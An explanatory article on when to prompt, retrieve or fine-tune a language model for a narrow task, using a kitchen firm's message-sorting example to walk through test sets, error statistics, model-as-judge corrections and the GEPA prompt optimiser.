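# Fine-tuning, prompting and retrieval for specialised AI applications: when training on a task pays

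## What prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning change

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their largest models for general use, so the same model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about tax law. Such a model, as supplied by its maker, is a general model. The strongest general models at a given time are frontier models.

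Many organisations want a model for a narrow task, such as assigning billing codes to medical records or sending bank complaints to the right desk. They can write better instructions for a general model (prompting), have software search their own documents for each request and add the relevant passages to the model's input (retrieval), or train a model further on examples of the task (fine-tuning). Prompting changes the instructions, retrieval changes the information supplied with them, and fine-tuning changes the model itself. Most of the differences in cost, speed and risk follow from what each method changes.

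### Tokens, weights and the context window

Language models process text as tokens, which can be as short as a single character or as long as a whole word. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for its Claude models. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives about four characters for its Gemini models, or 60 to 80 English words per 100 tokens. Customers pay by the token, and output costs more than input. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

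A model's weights are the numbers that determine which token it predicts. *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, run and train further), has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for any one token.

Training sets a model's weights. In pretraining, the maker has the model predict each next token in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The resulting model can continue a text but is not much good at answering questions, so the maker trains it again on examples of good answers and on human rankings of better and worse ones. Every general model on sale has already been fine-tuned in this way, and an organisation that fine-tunes one is adding another round.

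Running a model, unlike training it, does not change its weights. The model takes in the input, produces one token, adds that token to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. A correction that a user types on Monday does not affect answers on Tuesday unless other software has saved it and puts it back into the input.

That input is limited by the context window, which is all the text a model can draw on while it produces an answer. Anthropic likens it to working memory. It holds the instructions, the documents, the conversation so far and the answer itself. Anthropic's newer models have windows of a million tokens, or about 700,000 words. However, Anthropic's *Context windows* warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect it calls context rot. A firm that pastes its whole archive into every request may therefore get worse answers than one that picks three good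 pages.

The idea of specialising a model through its input alone is fairly recent. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) traces the practice of fine-tuning a model for each new task back to Google's BERT model of October 2018. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, handled many tasks when given only a few worked examples in its input. With examples in the prompt, it scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, well behind the 90.3 that Google's fine-tuned T5 had reached the year before with 11 billion weights. General models have improved greatly since then, and the choice between methods now depends on how much of that gap remains for a given task.

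### One message, three methods

Suppose a firm that sells kitchen goods receives millions of customer messages a month, and software sorts each one into one of 40 categories to send it to the right team. A prompted general model gets 15% of them wrong, while a small model trained on the firm's own past messages gets 10% wrong. With these illustrative figures, the trained model would send 50,000 fewer messages to the wrong team for every million received.

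One of those messages, about 20 tokens long, reads "I returned the second kettle three weeks ago and my card still shows both." The right category is "late refund", but "refund in progress", "charged twice" and "return not logged" are also plausible.

With prompting, the firm writes a fixed text that goes in front of every message. It names the 40 categories and defines each in, say, 30 words. That comes to 1,200 words, or 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, to sort a 20-word message. The firm can add a rule ("if the customer mentions a return, do not choose 'charged twice'") or a few example messages with their correct categories, which is called few-shot prompting. The firm pays to process all of this text with every message.

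The kettle message also depends on how long a refund normally takes, a fact it doesn't contain but retrieval can supply. The technique got its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). The paper's system split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and converted each into a vector, a list of numbers, using a method that gives similar vectors to a question and a passage that answers it. When a question came in, the system converted it too, then compared its vector with the passages' vectors by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. The passages with the highest sums, usually five or ten, went to the model along with the question.

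In the firm's case, the search would find the refund policy, which might promise the money within ten working days. Three weeks is fifteen working days, so the refund would be late. The firm could also store past messages with their correct categories and fetch the ones most like each new message to use as examples. OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* includes this step in its description of a typical project. In both cases the model's weights stay the same, and only its input text changes from one message to the next.

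Fine-tuning starts from past messages that staff have sorted. The training program gives the kettle message to the base model, the existing model that training starts from, and checks what probability it assigns to "late refund". If the probability is 0.4, the score is its negative logarithm, −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. A probability of 0.9 would score about 0.11 and a probability of 1 would score zero, so lower is better. For each weight it is set to change, the program works out whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the score, then adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. Over thousands of messages, these adjustments gradually make the model assign higher probabilities to the categories staff chose.

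Under the definition in Google's machine-learning glossary, fine-tuning can change all of a model's existing weights, change only some, or add new layers on top. A LoRA adapter similarly limits training to a small set of added weights. The firm ends up with its own version of the model and runs that instead. To do this, it must either download an open-weight model or use a maker that sells training as a service. Anthropic does not currently offer fine-tuning through its standard interface.

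After training, the prompt can shrink to little more than the message, because the model no longer needs those 40 definitions in it. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists shorter prompts among the advantages of fine-tuning. It adds that training can use more examples than would fit in any context window, and that a smaller, cheaper model may then be good enough.

Fine-tuning also helps when a task is hard to explain. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in *When to Fine-Tune — and When Not To*, recommends it for tasks, such as text classification, where nobody can write an unambiguous rule and human staff learn by seeing many cases. An experienced clerk at the kitchen firm may sort the kettle message correctly without being able to say why "charged twice" is the wrong label, and a prompt can contain only what somebody has put into words or shown in a few examples.

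### What the firm can change tonight

If the firm cuts its refund promise from ten working days to five, a system using retrieval can apply the new rule to the next message once someone replaces the policy document and the software indexes it. If the promise is in the prompt, someone edits a line. But if the trained model learned the ten-day cut-off from its examples, the firm has to relabel the old messages that the new rule affects, retrain the model, test it and put it into service. Until then, the model may still treat a seven-day-old return as a refund in progress. The same problem arises if the firm splits one category into two. Someone can update the prompt to list 41 categories within minutes, but the trained model has had no training examples of the new one.

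*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research systems, explains that knowledge in an outside store can be updated by editing the data. Updating knowledge in a model's weights takes either further training, which is expensive and can make the model lose things it had learned, or newer techniques that try to find and alter only the weights responsible for a particular fact. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) adds that the origin of a trained-in fact is hard to trace. With retrieval, the firm can show a customer or an auditor the passage that the software used.

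Lewis and colleagues tested whether replacing a model's retrieval index would update its answers. They built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy, then asked the model who held 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between those dates. The model's weights stayed the same throughout. With the 2016 index it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 index it named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. When the index and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders.

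The part of the system that wrote the answers had only 400 million weights, tiny by present standards, and "Who is the President of Peru?" is about as clear-cut as questions for a document store get. The exact percentages therefore don't carry over to current systems. It still holds that the answers followed the documents, and that having the right documents did not guarantee a correct answer, since nearly a third were wrong even with the right year's index.

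A system that uses retrieval can fail because of the search or the model. The search may return the wrong passage, or so many passages that the model misses the useful one. Or the model may get the right passage and misapply it. The software company C3 AI ran into something like this second problem with its own programming system, which does not appear in public training data. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that retrieval alone produced an 11% pass rate on the company's internal coding tests. Agents, which let a model work in several steps and call on other software, raised frontier models to around 60%, but each answer then took roughly two minutes. Lorica thinks the information was available but the models had not learned how the system worked. These are one company's figures on its own tests, and the company was explaining why it trains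 its own models. The pattern is still plausible, because documentation does not replace practice when a job is complicated enough.

### Combining the methods

OpenAI compares fine-tuning to taking six months of classes before an exam, and retrieval to having the textbook on the desk. It calls the methods "additive, not exclusive". The kitchen firm might train a small model on its 40 categories, use retrieval to supply the current refund policy, and keep a short prompt for this week's exceptions. For such combinations, OpenAI advises including retrieved passages in the training examples, so that the model trains on the kind of input it will receive in use. Lewis and colleagues also combined the methods in the system that gave RAG its name. They fine-tuned the answer-writing model together with the question encoder and left the document index unchanged.

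Adding a method does not always help, though. OpenAI's guide gives an example, using models that are now long out of date, in which the task is to correct faulty Icelandic sentences. Results are scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference answer out of 100. GPT-4 scored 62 with instructions alone and 70 with three examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised its score to 87. The same training brought the weaker GPT-3.5 to 78, higher than GPT-4 with three examples in the prompt. When OpenAI then added retrieval of further examples to the fine-tuned GPT-4, the score fell by four points. Perhaps the model had already learned in training what those extra examples could teach it, and they only interfered.

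How often organisations need fine-tuning is disputed. Ng guesses that perhaps 75% of the teams he sees using it could get good results with something simpler, but he knows no better way for the remaining 25%. His figure is a well-placed observer's impression rather than a count. Industry signals in spring 2026 conflicted. AInauten's *Shifting to AI model customization is an architectural imperative* summarises a sponsored article that *MIT Technology Review* published on 31 March. The article argued that customisation was imperative because tenfold leaps in general models were over. On 7 May OpenAI began closing its self-service fine-tuning, starting with organisations that had never used it.

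## Measuring the task and sorting the errors

Ng guesses that a quarter of the teams he sees need fine-tuning, but the kitchen firm can't tell from that whether it needs fine-tuning itself. Before choosing a method, it should measure the error rate on a test set of its own messages. A test set is a set of cases with known good answers, kept out of prompt writing and training. The firm will need the same cases later to check whether a better prompt, a search system, a newer general model or a trained model has improved the results.

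### Building the test set

The firm can start by drawing 500 messages at random from the last few months of traffic. If staff choose the messages by hand, they will tend to pick the unusual ones they remember, and the error rate will reflect those instead of typical traffic. But with 40 categories, a random sample of 500 averages only 12.5 messages per category, and some categories will get one or two. If a rare category is especially important, such as injuries from a faulty product, the firm can draw extra messages from it, then weight each category by its true share of traffic when calculating the overall error rate.

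Two experienced clerks then label every message without seeing each other's choices or any model's. How often they agree limits what the firm can measure. If they disagree on 8% of messages, a model with a 10% error rate may be making most of its errors on messages that the clerks also disagree on.

Raw agreement can overstate how reliable the labellers are, because people who mostly give the same answer will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest value that difference could have. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), two shipping experts reviewed an automatic grader's explanations and agreed about their quality 66% of the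 time, but chance alone would have produced 61%. Kappa was therefore (0.66 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.12. With 40 categories, chance agreement is usually low, so the kitchen firm's kappa should be close to its raw agreement unless one or two categories make up most of the traffic.

Labellers usually disagree most where a definition is vague. *PolyRoute* (Khan and K S, 2026) is a test of 322 customer messages in 12 languages, each of which goes to billing, technical support or "other". One model wrote and labelled the messages, and a second model from a different family labelled them again. The two agreed on 99% of the billing and technical messages but only 92% of the "other" ones. A payment problem caused by an outage, for example, could reasonably go to either department. Because models supplied all the texts and labels, the figures are weak evidence about real traffic, but a firm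 can use the same check on its own messages. It can then have a third person settle the disputed messages, rewrite the definitions that caused the disputes, and report the error rate with and without the disputed messages.

Faulty answer keys matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the remaining failures. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 coding problems, each reviewed by three experts before inclusion. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. The audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, and many of those tests rejected working code.

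The test set also has to stay separate from everything the firm uses to improve its system. The firm therefore needs a second set of labelled messages for trying out prompts and reading errors, called a development set, and a third for training if it decides to fine-tune. Suppose someone tries 20 equally good prompts on the test set, all with a true error rate of 15%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the best of the 20 would look about 3 points better than it is, just by luck. Similar prompts make similar mistakes, so the real distortion would be smaller, but it would still make the winning prompt look better than it is.

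Test answers can also leak into training through duplicate messages, as when customers send the same complaint twice or paste in the company's template. Khan and K S checked for copies by breaking every message into overlapping strings of five characters. For each pair of messages, they divided the number of strings found in both by the number found in either. No test message scored above 0.33 against any training message, and there were no exact duplicates. This method misses paraphrases. Putting all of one customer's messages on the same side of the split prevents some of those leaks, as does testing on messages later than any in the training set.

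The firm should keep all this in its own files. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company made its hosted testing platform, Evals, read-only on 31 October 2026 and scheduled its shutdown for 30 November.

### CursorBench, a test set made from real work

Cursor sells a coding tool that runs on its own models and those of several other companies. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which introduces one of its own models, describes CursorBench, a test set made from sessions between the company's engineers and coding agents. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. The median request is 390 characters long, against 1,185 to 3,055 in those benchmarks. In one task, the engineer writes only that a job ended in an error even though its second and third attempts succeeded, and asks for a fix. The model has to trace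 the fault through production logs, which also contain unrelated warnings, to a bug in the tool that converts the code before it runs.

Cursor gives four reasons for distrusting public benchmark scores. Many public tasks are isolated bug fixes or abstract puzzles, such as computing chess moves, that developers seldom face. The task descriptions are unnaturally precise, while real requests are vague and have several good solutions. The answers have leaked into training data. The tests mainly check whether the code works, though developers also care about readability, speed and cost. OpenAI found strong evidence of the leak. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact wording from the problem statement, for some SWE-bench Verified tasks.

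Public and private tests can also show very different gaps between the same models. In Cursor's own runs, GLM-5 and GPT-5.2 were 1.4 points apart on the public SWE-bench Multilingual and 13.8 points apart on the private CursorBench. CursorBench is not necessarily the better guide for other firms, because it contains the work of one company's engineers, and a firm that writes different software might see a different order.

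Private test sets can leak too. A footnote in Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* explains that the company left out the CursorBench result because an earlier snapshot of Cursor's code had accidentally got into the model's training data, giving it an advantage of unknown size. The company removed the data for future models and started on a larger update of the test. Cursor may also have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* calls it "an unusually neutral judge" because it supports every major frontier model alongside its own. But by July 2026, Musk's SpaceXAI, which sells the Grok models on the leaderboard, had acquired Cursor, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The research group Epoch AI republishes the scores but takes them from Cursor.

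A test set drawn from current work needs updating, and scores from before an update can't be compared with scores from after it. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on the third version of CursorBench. At the start of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting also had 61.3%, but on version 4.1, which has new long tasks and a longer time limit. The matching scores don't show that the two models perform equally well. The kitchen firm would have the same problem if it added a 41st category and kept plotting its scores as one line. To compare across versions, it would have to rerun the old systems on the new cases.

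Cursor lists cost next to accuracy, which is worth copying. Fable 5.2 scored 53.4% at its lowest effort setting, at an average of $4.26 per task. At its highest setting it scored eight points more, but the average cost rose to $48.11. Cursor also warns that small differences in score may not be statistically meaningful. How large a difference has to be depends on the number of cases.

### How many cases

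If a model gets 50 of 500 test messages wrong, its measured error rate is 10%. Another random 500 would give a slightly different figure. The usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 500) = 0.026,

or 2.6 points either way, so the true rate plausibly lies between 7.4% and 12.6%. Because the number of cases sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many cases: 2,000 messages would give 1.3 points.

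Error rates for single categories are much less precise. If a category has 12 test messages and the model gets 2 wrong, the simple formula is unreliable, and the Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, runs from about 5% to 45%. A report listing 40 separate error rates from 500 messages would be mostly noise.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If a faulty batch of kettles produced 60 of the 500 messages, the firm has fewer than 500 separate pieces of evidence. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a public exam of 12,032 questions. Of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models, 4 were too small for the test to establish reliably. The number rose to 6 after Kotawala accounted for similarities between questions in the same subject.

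### Comparing two systems on the same cases

The prompted model gets 75 of the 500 messages wrong (15%) and the trained model gets 50 wrong (10%). Taken separately, their intervals are 11.9% to 18.1% and 7.4% to 12.6%. They overlap, and it would be easy to conclude that the test can't tell the two apart. But both models sorted the same messages, so the firm can compare them one message at a time. Suppose the trained model fixes 60 of the prompted model's 75 errors and breaks 35 messages that the prompted model got right:

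| | Trained model right | Trained model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model right | 390 | 35 |
| Prompted model wrong | 60 | 15 |

The 390 messages that both got right and the 15 that both got wrong don't help to choose between them. That leaves 95. If the models were equally accurate, each of the 95 would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either one, and the question is whether 60 heads to 35 tails is too lopsided for a fair coin. McNemar's test answers it. Here is the version with a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 because counts move in whole steps. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula to compare language models:

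(|60 − 35| − 1)² / (60 + 35) = 576 / 95 = 6.06.

A statistic of 6.06 gives a p-value of about 0.014 on a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. If the two models were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 14 times in 1,000. The chi-square approximation is rough when there are fewer than 25 cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, so the software library *evalci* (2026) switches to an exact binomial test.

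The same five-point gap can be much stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how much the two models' errors overlap. If the trained model had fixed 30 errors and introduced only 5 new ones, the statistic would be 576 / 35, or 16.5, with a p-value below 0.0001. If it had fixed all 75 and introduced 50, the statistic would be 4.6 and the p-value about 0.03. Pairing removes the chance variation that affects both models, such as a batch with many hard messages. The more their mistakes overlap, the more of this variation it removes.

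How much this saves varies. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer cases than the usual unpaired formula. The kitchen firm would save less, since a small trained model and a large prompted one make rather different mistakes. For a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, Kotawala's formula comes down to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²,

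where g is the gap and d is the share of cases that one model gets right and the other wrong. With g at 0.05 and d at 0.19, n is about 590. Separate random samples would take about 680 messages for each model. To detect a two-point gap with the same amount of disagreement, the firm would need about 3,700 messages, and many of the improvements it will want to test later are that small.

The trained model's measured gain of five points has a margin of 3.8 points either way, so even with a p-value of 0.014, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 9 points. A firm working out whether training pays should do the calculation at both ends of that range.

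### Using a model as a judge

Software can easily check a category against a label, but it's harder to check a drafted reply to the customer with the two kettle charges, because many different replies would be good. Firms therefore often have another model grade the answers, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. The judge also makes mistakes, which change the score in predictable ways.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work through the arithmetic. Suppose a judge passes 90% of the good replies and rejects 70% of the bad ones. A system whose replies are good 85% of the time will then score 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15, or 81%. A better system, with 90% good replies, will score 84%. The judge has shrunk a five-point improvement to three. Anyone who knows the judge's two rates can undo this:

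true rate = (reported rate + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1),

which turns 0.81 back into 0.85.

To find the two rates, the firm has experts grade a sample of the replies the judge has graded. The sample needs enough bad replies as well as good ones. In one of the settings that Lee and colleagues worked out, narrowing the corrected score to a range of 10 points took about 200 expert labels, however many replies the judge had graded. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had too few labels in one dataset, with only three examples of the kind of error it was counting, and the correction produced error rates below zero in three cases out of four.

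The experts should grade without seeing the judge's verdict. In that study the labelling form displayed the verdict, which pulls the labels towards the judge's. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) has a sounder design, in which five experts regraded a sample without knowing the judge's verdict or which model had produced the answer. The judge agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. However, any mistakes the experts make carry over into the estimate of the judge's error rates, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out.

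Recent results on how far automatic graders can be trusted are mixed. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, had physicians break down each expected answer into small points that a grader could mark as met or not met. On 1,296 of these points, the automatic grader's kappa against the majority of three physicians was 0.86, while individual physicians averaged 0.81 against their colleagues. The grader did worse, at 0.70, on whether an answer had applied medical evidence properly, which was also where the physicians disagreed most.

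Judges do less well with looser questions. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human raters on code summaries, descriptions of code changes and the readability of code. It measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. In judging whether a summary of Java code covered the right content, a single human rater agreed with the rest of the panel at 0.84, while Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.59, GPT-5.5 0.52 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.49. All three models have since had successors. Still, none of the newer judges they tested beat the best judges from the original studies, which included GPT-4, in more than four of nine comparisons.

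*Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) comes closer to what a customer-service firm would do. It tested an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy. GPT-5.4 graded the answers from 0 to 2, with three graded examples in its prompt. Its kappa with the human graders was 0.40 on whether an answer stuck to the retrieved text and 0.14 on whether the answer was correct. It also scored correctness higher than people did, averaging 1.44 compared with their 1.24.

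Using several judge models doesn't necessarily help. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judge models agreed much more closely than three human annotators did about how comprehensive a legal analysis was. Yet each model's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. The models' agreement therefore didn't prove that they were right, although the human average was itself an unreliable standard because the annotators hardly agreed with one another.

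A judge that is accurate overall can still distort a comparison. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied an automatic scorer that flagged unsupported claims about films, cities and scientists that do not exist. Its overall F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.916 out of 1, but its false-alarm rate ran from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on how the prompt had pressed the model. One difference between two prompts was 9.3 points according to the scorer and 2.3 points according to the reference labels. Those labels came from another model, so the study measures how far two automatic graders diverge, not how accurate either is. The kitchen firm faces the same risk, because a trained model and a prompted one write in different styles and a judge may score one style more generously. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response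 Clinical Questions* (2026) adds that judges may favour their own outputs. The firm should therefore have experts check the judge on both systems' answers to the same messages, and check again whenever it changes the judge model.

Grading only the final answer can give credit for invalid methods. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found that between 8% and 44% of the answers credited to frontier models on hard science questions came from invalid shortcuts, such as guessing a formula and checking that it fitted. The study's panel of judges matched the experts' verdicts about 75% of the time but caught only 61% of the shortcuts the experts flagged.

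### Four tests for sorting the errors

An error rate shows how much a firm could gain, but not which method would work best. To choose a method, the firm has to read the errors, and it should read those in the development set so that nobody tunes a prompt to the test set. Suppose the development set also has 500 messages, of which the prompted model gets 75 wrong. Someone should first recheck the labels on those 75, since OpenAI's audit shows how many persistent failures can come from mistakes in the test itself. Four tests then sort the remaining errors.

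The cheapest check is to repeat the request, perhaps ten times. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same message can get different answers. If the kettle message comes back as "late refund" six times and "refund in progress" four times, the model is inconsistent between the two categories. A sharper definition may fix this, or the firm can pay for several runs and take the majority answer. If all ten answers are "refund in progress", more runs won't help.

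Repetition also provides a baseline for the other three tests, because some of the 75 errors will disappear on a second try with nothing changed. If 10 do, and adding a document then fixes 12, the document has done almost nothing. A change can also break answers that were right, so each test should cover all 500 messages and count the answers it breaks.

Next, someone finds the correct document and pastes it into the prompt by hand. For the kettle message, this is the refund policy with its ten-working-day promise. If the error disappears, the model lacked a fact, and the remedy is retrieval, or a better search if the firm already uses retrieval. If the error stays, a better search won't help, because the model had the right page and misapplied it. This seems to have happened with C3 AI's programming system. The medical test by Zhao and colleagues separates these steps in a similar way. On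 cases built from real laboratory reports, ten models averaged 0.77 out of 1 for picking out the relevant patient information, but only 0.37 for applying the evidence and 0.17 for matching it to the patient. The last score is low partly because an answer earned credit on that step only if it named a source.

The third test adds five or ten past messages like the failed one to the prompt, with their correct categories. If that fixes the error, the model could do the task but lacked the firm's conventions, such as the rule that a return older than ten working days always outranks a double charge. The remedy is to keep the examples in the prompt. The firm should also try 5, 20 and 50 examples. Errors that are still falling at 50 are the best early sign that training will help, because the task probably depends on more cases than a prompt can hold at a reasonable cost.

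Finally, the firm sends the same prompt to a stronger model, or to the same model at a higher effort setting. If the error disappears, the original model was not capable enough. The firm can send the hard messages to the stronger model, wait for that ability to get cheaper, or train a small model on the stronger one's answers (distillation). If the strongest model available makes the same mistake, the message and prompt may not contain enough information for any model to work out the answer. Sometimes the customer has left out the order number, and the right response is to ask for it.

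More than one test will fix many of the errors, and the cheapest remedy should then come first. The counts are precise enough to choose what to try next but not to forecast the gain. If supplying a document fixes 20 of the 75 errors, for example, the share is 27%, give or take 10 points. The case for training is strongest for errors that persist across repeated runs, with the right document and with the strongest model, but become rarer with every batch of examples added to the prompt.

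## How far better prompts go

Training is for errors that remain with a good prompt, so the kitchen firm needs a good prompt before it can count them. The usual order is to write clear instructions, fix the output format, add worked examples, select examples separately for each message, and then let software search for better wording. The firm should measure the error rate on its development set after each step, because any step can make the results worse.

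### Definitions, edge cases and output format

Whenever two clerks disagreed about a development message and a third person settled it, the first draft of the prompt can state the reason for the decision as a rule. One such rule might be, "If the customer returned an item more than ten working days ago and still sees the charge, choose 'late refund', even if the customer also complains of paying twice." The prompt should also cover awkward messages, such as those with two complaints or no order number.

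Definitions can matter a great deal when a model's training data doesn't include a company's conventions. Plumb (2026), in *PayPal says its AI assistant went from 43% to 95% accuracy*, reports that PayPal's internal data assistant answered only 43% of questions correctly, even though it had access to vetted data. By PayPal's own figures, accuracy rose to 95% with the same model after the company added the definitions, query patterns and procedures that its staff use to turn the data into answers. PayPal keeps this material in a separate store, so the gain has as much to do with supplying information as with wording. Still, a general model's poor first result may mostly reflect a lack of written information about how the company works.

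The output format matters because software will read the answer. An answer such as "This customer is waiting for a refund" shows the right understanding but matches none of the 40 category names. The prompt should ask for one name from the list and nothing else, and the list should include a name for messages that fit no other category. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) restricted answers in this way in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, where one prompt allowed only "True" or "False" and another only the correct option.

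### Choosing the examples

Krazius and colleagues compared ways of using examples with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They tested it on 200 questions from each of six datasets, which covered arithmetic, logical fallacies, navigation puzzles, reading comprehension, social situations and facts. With instructions alone, it averaged 74.5%. Putting 200 worked examples into every prompt raised the average to 77.8%, and 300 did slightly worse than 200. When a search system instead picked the five examples most similar to each question from a pool of 300, the average was 78.3%.

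For the kitchen firm, these versions differ mainly in length. At about 30 tokens each, 200 fixed examples add 6,000 tokens to every request, while five similar ones add 150. Similar examples also show the distinction that matters for the message being sorted. The prompt for the kettle message would include past messages about unpaid refunds and double charges instead of questions about delivery times. If clerks mislabelled some of those past messages, though, the model may copy their mistakes.

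The benefit varied with the task. Prompting with similar examples raised accuracy on elementary maths from 54.5% to 66.0%, and on detecting logical fallacies, a sorting task rather like the firm's, from 78.0% to 85.5%. On reading comprehension, where each question comes with the passage that answers it, plain instructions did best at 90.0%. Krazius and colleagues tested each dataset's clear winner against the runner-up and found no significant difference, though a test of 200 questions would rarely detect one. They did not run the same test on the gains from examples over plain instructions, so it is unclear how reliable those gains are.

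### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Rewriting a prompt by hand is slow, and people tend to fix whichever error they saw last. Automatic prompt optimisation has a model do the rewriting and uses cases with known answers to decide which versions to keep. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced one such method, *GEPA* (short for Genetic-Pareto).

GEPA needs two sets of labelled messages, one for finding mistakes and one for scoring prompts. It starts with a simple prompt, scores it on every message in the scoring set and puts it in a pool. It then repeats four steps:

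1. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a small batch from the first set. Agrawal and colleagues used three cases at a time.
2. Record the input, the model's reasoning, its answer and a written comment, such as "Wrong: the return was fifteen working days ago, so the refund is late."
3. Give the prompt and these records to a model, and ask it to work out which instructions led to the mistakes and rewrite them.
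4. Run the new prompt on the same batch. If it scores no better, discard it. Otherwise, score it on the whole scoring set and add it to the pool.

GEPA keeps a pool of prompts because the best one so far is often a poor one to keep rewriting. For each message in the scoring set, it records which prompts have the top score. It sets aside any prompt if another scores at least as well on every message and better on at least one. Then it picks at random from the rest, favouring prompts that lead on more messages. A prompt that is mediocre overall but is the only one to sort injury reports correctly can therefore stay in the pool, and later rewrites can build on it. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average. On four tasks, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when GEPA always rewrote the current best prompt.

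One starting prompt in the experiments told the model only to produce a search query from a question and a summary of the documents found so far. GEPA's version was many times longer and explained that the second search should look for what the first had missed. In its example, the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question asks about the wider region, so the query should name the region.

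### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with two other methods on Qwen3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. MIPROv2 is an earlier prompt optimiser that searches for good combinations of instructions and worked examples. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, so it scores the model's own attempts and adjusts the weights. The scores are out of 100:

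| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (keeping private details from an outside model) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
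| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GRPO used 24,000 scored attempts on each task, while GEPA used 1,839 to 7,051 and MIPROv2 used 2,270 to 6,926. On GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public, the average score rose from 53.0 to 65.2 with GEPA and to 58.7 with MIPROv2. GEPA's runs on that model cost $86 in total.

These results favour GEPA partly because it could use written comments, such as a list of the documents a search had missed, while GRPO received only a score. Reinforcement learning projects can also use hundreds of thousands of attempts, so GRPO might have improved further with more. GRPO did win on AIME, where better instructions may not make up for a lack of mathematical skill. In this experiment, though, rewriting prompts with a few thousand attempts improved a small model more than adjusting its weights with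 24,000.

### Later tests of prompt optimisers

Tests on newer models have found smaller gains, and sometimes none. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA on two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, starting from one-line prompts and using Claude Opus 4.8 to do the rewriting. On 250 competition maths problems, GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen. On 500 HotpotQA questions, it improved neither model, and for Qwen it returned the original line unchanged. A longer handwritten prompt scored 2.1 points lower than the single line on DeepSeek and 2.4 points lower on Qwen.

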